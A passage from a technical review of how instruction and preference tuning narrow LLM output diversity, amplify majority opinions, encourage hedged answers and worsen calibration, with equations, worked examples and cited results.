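The base models provide more direct evidence. Given a plain sentence to complete, they compared time to many things, from rubber bands to worms. When the prompt began with the chatbot-style opening "Sure! Happy to help", Llama chose a river 87% of the time, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 chose a thief 85% and 76% of the time. For nostalgia, the most common comparison appeared only 16% to 31% of the time. So a base model can produce narrow assistant-style responses as well as more varied text, and SFT may work partly by selecting the assistant style. But these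 preferences need not come from ordinary human writing. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have converged so readily because its pretraining data included more text that resembles instruction tuning.

Tuning can also change which answer is most common. The base version of Olmo 3 7B used the thief most often, but the paper's sample answers from the tuned versions all use the river. In the Llama models, the most common vehicle for some topics also changed between the base and tuned versions.

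Karouzos and colleagues argue instead that the composition of the tuning data determines the collapse in diversity. They cite the Olmo 3 Instruct line, where SFT on broader data recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

The amount of data explains much of the disagreement. In the metaphor experiments, the base model's preferences largely decided the outcome when there was one new example per topic. In the survey experiments, the three narrow models also stayed near their starting ratios with the smallest training sets, but a few thousand varied answers brought them to the human level. Developers tune their models on far more data, often millions of examples, so the data probably affect the finished model's diversity more than pretraining does. Pretraining may still decide which answer a model falls back on when there is little data, which would help explain why separately trained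 models so often agree.

Fortier and colleagues suspect that changes to tuning alone will not be enough to restore variety. The survey results count against this, but a survey question lists its possible answers, while a request for a metaphor requires the model to generate its own. A stronger test would be to fine-tune a base model on many people's metaphors for time and see whether it compares time to a river less often.

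## Loss of minority views when preferences are pooled

On a contested question, varied wording is worth little if every answer expresses the same opinion. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines several ways a model can be pluralistic, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses its terms. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does. If 40% of that population opposes a policy, about 40% of the model's samples oppose it. A steerable model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective when a user asks. A model can have one property without the other. For example, it might always give the majority view by default but still argue the minority's case well on request.

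### How a majority of 60% becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the reward model fits their choices exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two rewards is then

$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \log 1.5 \approx 0.405$$

Putting this into the formula for the RLHF target gives

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \cdot 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

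The split between A and B in the target therefore depends on both $\beta$ and the reference model:

| $\beta$ | Reference 50:50 | Reference 60:40 | Reference 40:60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60:40 | 69:31 | 50:50 |
| 0.5 | 69:31 | 77:23 | 60:40 |
| 0.1 | 98:2 | 99:1 | 97:3 |

When the reference model favours neither side, $\beta = 1$ reproduces the raters' split. If the reference model already favours A by 60:40, the majority's preference is counted twice, through the reference model and through the reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power, so the reference model has little effect.

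*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same result and reports that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. In its example, 80% of people prefer one answer, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. These figures depend on the reward keeping the scale of the Bradley–Terry fit.

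The target itself has the 98:2 split, so a policy that matched it perfectly would have the same split. Premise 3 therefore does not contribute to this loss. Minimizing forward KL to the same target would preserve the minority's 2% but would not restore the 40%.

With a forward-KL penalty and an even reference model, the split is still about 60:40 at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it is 89:11, compared with 98:2 under reverse KL. A mass-covering penalty therefore reduces the amplification but does not remove it.

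### Matching the raters' proportions

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse", where the model virtually disregards minority preferences. They trace it to the reference model. If that model gives A 99 times as often as B, the target at $\beta = 1$ keeps that ratio even when raters are evenly divided. They also point out that replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence does not help, because the target still depends on the reference model's probabilities.

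To remove the bias, they look for a regulariser $R$ that makes the optimal policy proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which reproduces the raters' proportions. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y) + R(\pi(y))\big]$$

At the optimum, the derivative must be the same for every answer, so $r(y) + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ is constant. For the desired policy, $r(y)$ equals $\log \pi(y)$ plus a constant. Substituting this and integrating gives

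$$\big(\pi R(\pi)\big)' = -\log \pi + \text{constant} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so only $-\log \pi$ matters. Its average is the policy's entropy. Preference matching therefore means maximising reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy and no reference model.

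This objective is also a reverse KL. In their proof, Xiao and colleagues rewrite it as $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{match}})$ plus a constant, where $p_{\text{match}}$ is proportional to $e^r$. So the supposedly mode-seeking divergence preserves the minority's share exactly if the target contains that share and the model can represent the target.

But dropping the reference model makes the text worse. Most possible token sequences are nonsense, and only the reward model in the new objective favours natural language, though it may score nonsense inaccurately. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model, this way, its perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 7.15 with the new objective and 5.48 under standard RLHF. They therefore use a conditional version, which applies the matching term only to responses to which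 the reference model assigns a high enough probability and keeps the usual penalty for the rest.

To test it, they took pairs of responses to the same prompt and compared how the policy and the reward model split probability between the two. They measured the mismatch with a KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. At $\beta = 1$, the setting their theory requires, the averages were:

| | Llama-2-7B | OPT-1.3B |
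|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 1.17 |
| Conditional matching, best threshold | 1.57 | 0.89 |

The mismatch is still large. A policy that always chose a response the reward model assigned only 21% would score about 1.57. The paper's main result for OPT is a larger improvement, from 1.16 to 0.68, but it comes from runs at $\beta = 0.1$, in which the researchers divided the reward by $\beta$ before matching it, reasoning that the scaled reward may be closer to the true one. If the unscaled reward was already accurate, the policy was matching amplified preferences.

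The measure also compares particular texts rather than opinions. Xiao and colleagues found that their reference models usually gave one response in a pair nearly all the probability, and they suspect that differences in length are the cause. Each extra token lowers a text's probability, so a long answer can look far less likely than a short one that expresses the same view. Length also affects the entropy bonus. At $\beta = 1$, the matched Llama model's answers averaged 254 tokens, compared with 108 under standard RLHF, but its reported entropy was lower, at 0.79 compared with 1.05. Those values are too small to be totals for whole answers and are presumably averages per token. Multiplying them by length gives about 201 for the matched model and 113 for standard RLHF, so much of the matched model's bonus may have come from longer answers.

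### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but reduce its influence. They start by splitting the KL penalty into two parts:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\, H(\pi)$$

Here $H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \pi]$ is the entropy, and $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}]$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy's answers are unlikely under the reference model. Standard RLHF gives both the same weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight $\gamma$:

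$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] + \gamma\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At the optimum, $r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \gamma \log \pi(y)$ is the same for every answer, so

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\gamma}\, e^{r(y)/\gamma}$$

This is equivalent to the entropy bonus that GX-Chen and colleagues analyse, with $\gamma = \beta + \eta$. At $\gamma = 1$ the raters' preferences keep their original proportions, apart from a weaker pull from the reference model. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that also splits 60:40, a 60:40 preference becomes 61:39.

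The formula is also the RLHF target raised to the power $\beta/\gamma$, so the ratio $\gamma/\beta$ works like a sampling temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens each token's probabilities separately, which can introduce errors in the middle of an otherwise good answer. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a DPO version of the objective and found that their method lost less quality than ordinary temperature for a similar gain in diversity.

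The new method also helped with hard mathematics problems. On the hardest part of GSM8K, DPO solved 48.8% of problems within 128 attempts, DPO with a token temperature of 1.1 solved 54.1%, and the new method at $\gamma/\beta = 1.1$ solved 58.3%. On problems of medium difficulty, plain DPO was the best, at 85.3% compared with 81.1%.

The settings that worked well for mathematics restore very little of a minority's share. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an even reference model, a 60:40 preference becomes:

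| $\gamma/\beta$ | Split between A and B |
|---|---|
| 1 (standard RLHF or DPO) | 98:2 |
| 1.2 | 97:3 |
| 2 | 88:12 |
| 10 | 60:40 |

Slocum and colleagues report that quality eventually falls as the temperature rises, and that the best results lie between standard training and proportional representation. One reason may be that some disagreement is noise. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the dataset the study used for chat, and much of this is probably random error. Amplifying the majority view would then cancel out individual mistakes, as a vote does.

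In a separate test, they had models respond 32 times to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online questionnaire, and used GPT-4o mini to rate how far each response agreed with the statement. At $\gamma/\beta = 2$, the ratings were more spread out than with DPO. DPO at a token temperature of 1.4 had a similar spread, but some of its text was incoherent. The test shows that the opinions were more varied, but not whether each opinion was as common as it is among people, because it did not compare the models with any group of people.

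Xiao and colleagues prove that without a KL penalty, the best policy gives the majority's answer every time, even if the majority is only 51%. The penalty's entropy term protects minority views, although Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of these views to the penalty. Both remedies strengthen the entropy term relative to the reward or the reference model, so the problem is better described as a weak penalty than as the wrong divergence.

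### Groups with opposite preferences

Even a policy that matches the pooled preferences exactly does not know which raters wanted what. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, analyse this by dividing raters into groups. If group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the comparisons and prefers A to B with probability $p_u$, the reward model's loss is lowest when it predicts the weighted average:

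$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u(A \succ B)$$

Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that chooses A nine times in ten, and the other 20% belong to a group that chooses B nine times in ten. Together they choose A with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. A reward fitted to the pooled choices favours A by $\log(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$, whereas a reward fitted to the smaller group would favour B by $\log 9 \approx 2.20$. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF on the pooled reward yields a model that produces B about 0.003% of the time, although raters chose B 26% of the time.

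Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the distance between the shared reward's parameters $\phi$ and the parameters $\phi_u$ that would fit group $u$:

$$\|\phi - \phi_u\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how much the group's preferences differ from those of the other groups, and $D$ limits the size of the features the reward model uses to calculate its scores. The bound is higher for small and distinctive groups. A second theorem gives a similar bound on how much reward such a group loses when developers train one policy on the shared reward.

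They call this an impossibility result. It rules out serving every group equally well with one reward, but it doesn't rule out distributional pluralism. In the two-answer example, the average of 74:26 is exactly the population's split, and a policy could reproduce it by preference matching. Steerability requires knowing what each group prefers, and that information is lost in the pooled reward.

In their larger experiment, GPT-4 played the part of users from two groups with different tastes. The researchers trained one reward model on a mixture of the groups' choices and tested how often it predicted each group's preferences:

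| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even at 2:1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would.

Their remedy learns a separate reward model for each group without group labels. It repeatedly assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, then retrains each model on its assigned users. The policy then maximises the reward of whichever group is currently worst off, with the usual KL penalty. On one pair of groups, the resulting model beat the starting model, Tulu2-7B, in 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60.0% for the other. With standard RLHF on data with a 10:1 majority, the rates were 55.1% and 45.1%. These rates come from only 50 prompts, so small differences mean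 little, but in all three pairs of groups the minority's rate under standard RLHF was lower at 10:1 than at 1:1.

Helping the worst-off group is not the same as proportional representation. If two groups want opposite answers equally strongly and the reference model is even, the best policy gives each answer half of the time, whether the groups are the same size or one is nine times as large. (If there is a compromise that both groups like well enough, it gives that instead.)

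### Opinion surveys before and after tuning

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with US survey respondents on the OpinionQA benchmark. Xiao and colleagues cite the paper's finding that models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%. The tuned models were trained with either supervised or reinforcement learning, so comparing them with base models does not isolate the effect of preference tuning. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues also reported early evidence that standard tuning reduces distributional pluralism.

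A broader comparison comes from Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*. They tested base models and their released instruction-tuned versions on seven datasets with known answer distributions, including surveys, ratings and random draws. For each question they took the model's probabilities for the valid answers, rescaled them to sum to 1, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true distribution. Here are the results for two of the opinion datasets, where lower is better:

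| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Habermas, Gemma 3 12B | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Habermas, Qwen3 14B | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
| Habermas, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |

Instruction tuning made the match worse in 20 of the 21 comparisons across all datasets. The exception was Llama on random draws from an urn. The rescaling makes the base models look better than they are, because they put only about half of their probability on valid answers.

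The last column shows the paper's own method, supervised fine-tuning on a large collection of tasks with varied answers. The training data did not include the seven test datasets. Each training example contains several answers from the same person or distribution, so the model learns to adjust its predictions as it sees more of them. The method beat the base model in 10 of the 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. Like the survey experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, this result suggests that supervised training can preserve the spread of opinion if the training data contain it.

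*Spectrum Tuning* also measured steerability by giving models examples of a person's answers and asking them to predict the next one. Across a wider set of tasks that required adapting to such examples, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary capability tests, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so the tuned models had not become worse at learning from examples in general.

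Much of the damage was overconfidence. Gemma's accuracy at predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% after instruction tuning. But its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability it gave the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. Amplified preferences would have this effect, since they raise the leading answer's probability without necessarily changing which answer leads. Supervised training on prompts with only one answer could do the same, and the released models had been through several kinds of training.

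Karouzos and colleagues tested open-ended answers with PRISM, a set of prompts on contested topics. On these prompts, the Olmo 3 Think line lost 78% of the base model's embedding diversity, more than its average over all tasks. Yet the NLI classifier still detected contradiction between its answers more often than agreement, which was not the case for the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions in the Think answers reflected a real range of opinions or incoherence, so the drop in embedding diversity alone does not show that the model lost minority views.

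Alternatively, each answer may cover more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) sampled five answers per question for a set of contested yes-or-no questions and used GPT-4 to classify them. Answers from the base version of Llama 2 mostly argued for one side, while those from the chat version more often presented both. The chat version's answers were more alike, which lowered distributional pluralism, but a user who read only one answer was more likely to see the minority view.

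### When matching opinion is the wrong goal

Proportional answers are useful for simulating a survey, where a researcher draws many samples. Someone who asks a question once gets only one sample, so whether they see a minority view depends on chance. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues list further problems. A proportional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Developers also have to decide which population the model should represent, and for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how often people give each answer. Preference data are a poor substitute for a survey because they record which answer raters liked better, not which view they hold.

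The objection is strongest for questions of fact. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a true answer and 30% prefer a common misconception. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, preference matching would repeat the misconception 30% of the time, while standard RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$ would repeat it about 0.02% of the time. Amplifying the majority preference helps here only because the majority is right. If 70% of raters shared the misconception, preference matching would give the true answer 30% of the time, and standard RLHF would almost never give it.

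For the same reason, losing variety does not always mean losing pluralism. The Think line's embedding diversity fell by 79% on TruthfulQA, about as much as on PRISM, and Karouzos and colleagues discuss the two results together as a failure to represent a range of perspectives. But TruthfulQA's questions cover subjects on which misconceptions are common, so some of the lost variety may have been false answers.

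Xiao and colleagues accept this limit and recommend preference matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion. But their training objective does not distinguish these prompts from others, and neither does Soft Preference Learning, which uses the same entropy weight for every prompt. To follow their recommendation, developers would need to separate questions of opinion from questions of fact before training, and people disagree about how to classify some questions.

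## Hedged answers

A tuned model may also answer a contested question without taking a side. The theory of divergences seems to offer an explanation, because a mass-covering fit puts probability between the target's modes, and a compromise seems to lie between two opinions. But people use "hedging" for several different things. Here are three models that hedge when a user asks whether the voting age should be 16:

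| Answers over many samples | Spread of answers | Views in each answer | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half argue for it and half against | High | One | No |
| Every answer sets out both cases | Low | Two | No |
| Every answer is "I'm not sure, but probably yes" | Low | One | Yes |

Mass-covering describes only how a model spreads probability across answers. When a mass-covering model cannot match its target distribution, it also produces answers that have zero probability under the target, like the impossible pairs in Minka's example. In text, the equivalent might be an essay that starts by arguing for a lower voting age and ends by arguing against it. An essay that weighs both cases fairly is a separate, coherent answer, and spreading probability over one-sided essays does not necessarily make a model more likely to write a balanced one.

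A model can even be noncommittal and collapsed at once, as text-davinci-002 was on the question of whether bugs are real.

### When a compromise earns the highest reward

Suppose answer A argues one side of a question, B argues the other, and H sets out both. Two groups of users value them as follows:

| | A | H | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (55% of users) | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Group B (45% of users) | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
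| Average | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

H has the highest average value, although nobody likes it best. If the reward equals the average value, the reference model gives all three answers equal probability, and $\beta = 0.05$, then the RLHF target makes H $e^{0.15/0.05} \approx 20$ times as likely as A and about 150 times as likely as B. H therefore gets 95% of the probability.

Here the hedging results from concentration. At $\beta = 1$, H would have only 38% of the probability, and one-sided answers would have the rest. If a policy had to drop some of the target's modes, it would drop A and B and hedge every time. Premise 3 would therefore make the hedging worse, while forward KL to the same target would help keep the one-sided answers.

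### What comparisons reveal about a compromise

In practice, the reward model learns from pairwise choices, without knowing which group each rater belongs to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible answers, it is

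$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $P(a \succ b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $a$ to $b$, and it is 1/2 when $a$ and $b$ are the same answer. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs of answers appear equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

The result follows from setting the derivative of the reward model's loss to zero, which gives

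$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count times the number of answers. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count has a higher score.

If every rater always picks the answer they value more, A beats H, A beats B, and H beats B, each in 55% of comparisons. A has the highest Borda count and H the second highest. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives rewards of about 0.13 for A, 0 for H and −0.13 for B.

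Real raters are less consistent. Suppose each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with that rater's own values, so that small differences produce choices close to a coin toss. Raters in group A then choose A over H 57% of the time, and raters in group B choose H over A 67% of the time, because they care more about the difference. Overall, H beats A in 53% of comparisons and B in 56%. The same population therefore leads to very different targets at $\beta = 0.05$:

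| Source of the reward | A | H | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 5% | 95% | 1% |
| Perfectly consistent choices | 93% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Noisy choices | 6% | 94% | 1% |

Consistent choices lead to the majority amplification described earlier, while noisy ones lead to nearly uniform hedging. The noise helps H because it reflects how strongly people feel. If all the values were ten times as large, raters would make fewer inconsistent choices and A would come first again.

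The ranking also depends on which other answers developers include in the comparisons. Suppose raters are perfectly consistent, and developers add a poor answer C, which group A values at 0.1 and group B at 0.3. Everyone prefers H to C, but only 55% prefer A to C. H now wins an average of 67% of comparisons against the other three answers, while A still wins 55%, so the reward model ranks H first even though most raters prefer A to H. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to rank first an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

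Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. If both groups valued H at 0.1 instead of 0.7, H would have the lowest average, but perfectly consistent raters would make the same choices among A, H and B. Their own example is a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to omit it, although the few who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it.

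The two rankings agree if individual values vary around the average independently and in the same way for every answer. The example with A, H and B doesn't meet that condition, because people agree about H but disagree about A and B.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each answer. They tested this on ratings that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One of their models, which judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its estimated distribution, did so 13% of the time. On questions of opinion, this cautious rule would probably increase hedging, since no group values H below 0.7.

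### How many views one answer covers

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* showed with Llama 2 that two-sided answers can become more common after tuning. But a base model can move in this direction without any tuning. With three worked examples in the prompt, its answers became more than five times as long, more alike and more consistent in their stance. This change involved no reward or KL penalty, so a divergence cannot have caused it.

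An answer that avoids taking a side may still leave out most opinions. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues call an answer Overton-pluralistic if it covers the whole range of reasonable views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models for this, using 60 questions and 1,208 participants in the United States. Participants wrote their own views, voted on each other's statements and rated how well each model's answer represented them. The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar opinions, and counted a group as represented if its average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

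The models' answers represented an average of 39% of the groups. Representing exactly one group per question would score 17%, so the answers covered more than one view on average. But when the researchers weighted groups by size, seven of the eight models scored below 52%, the score for representing only the largest group each time. Even the best answers from all eight models together missed 31% of the groups.

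Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with an earlier study of perceived political slant. Models that people had judged more neutral tended to represent fewer views, with a correlation of −0.41. Only seven models appear in both studies, so this could easily be chance, but bland centrist answers could also produce the pattern, because they favour neither party and represent few people. Vague answers can also look broader than they are. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which studies biases in preference models, creates vague answers by having a model mention many aspects of a topic without detail on any.

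Developers can also reward two-sided answers directly. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral answer as one that people on opposing sides both approve of, which makes H attractive in the example. A refusal has no slant but can still fail this standard if neither side approves of it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses GRPO, an algorithm that many people blame for mode collapse, to train models to present several perspectives in one answer. The reward is based on matching these to reference perspectives.

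Coverage also depends on what the prompt reveals about the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's written answers into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer includes. Models covered fewer claims when the prompt revealed the user's belief. The three-answer example predicts this, because H is the best choice for an unknown user, but a user from group A would rate A higher.

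There is still little evidence on coverage. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed work available by mid-October 2026 and found 29 papers that specified both a kind of pluralism and a group of people to compare the model with. Only four studied Overton pluralism. No known study has changed only the divergence and counted how many views each answer covers.

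### Confidence after tuning

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 drew attention to a loss of calibration after tuning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the finding that RLHF can harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

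Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. In percentage points, the errors were:

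| | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its base version but worse calibrated. The chat format accounts for a small part of the increase in calibration error. Models were also, on average, 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when the user supplied it.

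The tuned models did not make up for this by expressing more doubt in words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in each of the four options on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The calibration error was 27 to 41 points for the base models and 44 to 57 for the tuned models in the chat format.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the largest group's share. By this measure, a model that gives the same answer 50 times is 100% confident. Diversity collapse therefore shows up as overconfidence unless the model is nearly always right.

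Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while tuned models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model. This suggests that preference tuning causes the overconfidence, but the evidence comes from only one family.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training loss. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on 60% of them, it can lower its cross-entropy loss by reducing its confidence to 60%. They argue that pretraining and SFT make such easy improvements, provided the model can predict in advance how likely it is to give each answer. Reward maximisation gives no such incentive. Reasoning step by step before answering can also stop confidence from matching accuracy, because the model often can't predict its final answer at the start. On mathematics problems,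 base models that reasoned this way were underconfident, because their most common answer was usually right but made up too small a share of their answers.

A reward for correct answers can harm calibration. Suppose a model cannot tell a set of questions apart, and answers X with probability 70% and Y with probability 30%. X is right for 70% of the questions and Y for the other 30%, so the model is perfectly calibrated, and X earns an average reward of 0.7 against 0.3 for Y. At $\beta = 0.1$, the RLHF target multiplies the odds of X by $e^{0.4/0.1} \approx 55$, which raises its probability to 99%. The chance that a sampled answer is correct rises from 58% to 70%, but the model is now overconfident in X, which is still right for only 70% of the questions.

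With a forward-KL penalty of the same strength, the target gives X 94%. A policy that matched either target would be overconfident, so calibration can suffer even if the policy drops no modes. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) addresses the problem through the reward, which gives correct answers a bonus for agreeing with the model's other answers to the question and incorrect answers a bonus for disagreeing with them.

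Some of the damage is easy to reverse. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that DPO models were the worst calibrated of those it compared, and that rescaling their probabilities with a temperature improved their calibration. This is consistent with the idea that tuning sharpened the probabilities too much, as in the example.

### Rewards for sounding certain

Preference tuning can also make models less likely to express uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that all the reward models it tested gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, and that RLHF models overstated their confidence on several datasets. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it expressed uncertainty. The reward models' accuracy at choosing correct answers fell by an average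 of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

The bias may start earlier, with the demonstrations. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counted phrases that strengthen or weaken a claim in four instruction-tuning datasets. In all but the Tulu 3 data, most were strengthening phrases. Scoring rules also discourage hedging. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, so a model trained to maximize its score should never say "I don't know".

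Some preference data favour hedged wording, however. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which the model GPT-4V rated answers about pictures. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. The share of answers with at least one hedging expression differed much less, at 60.6% of preferred answers and 55.5% of rejected ones. The list of hedging expressions includes "suggests", which may introduce an inference from a picture rather than express doubt. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the task and the rater.

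### Divergences and calibration

No known study has tested whether the choice of divergence changes how often a model expresses doubt in words. For token probabilities, there is a theoretical link. Zucchet and Linderman prove that when training with forward KL has converged,

$$\text{student's entropy} = \text{teacher's entropy} + \mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$$

with each term averaged over the training contexts. A student that cannot match its teacher is therefore less certain than the teacher on average. The same holds for pretraining and SFT, with the source of the text as the teacher. Reverse KL has no such guarantee.

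Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiment in *Beyond Reverse KL*, the paper that introduced f-DPO. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human preferences with six different penalties. The forward-KL penalty gave the highest entropy, 13.01 compared with 12.25 for reverse KL, but the model predicted only 54% of raters' choices correctly, compared with 67% for reverse KL. Calibration error on those predictions rose during training. Wang and colleagues credit a larger $\beta$, rather than any particular divergence, with limiting the rise.

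They also prove that tuning can raise the calibration error by at most $2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, averaged over prompts, where the KL is between the tuned and original models. The proof works for either direction of the KL. But calibration error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the KL reaches 1/8. A tuned model can easily exceed that on a long answer.
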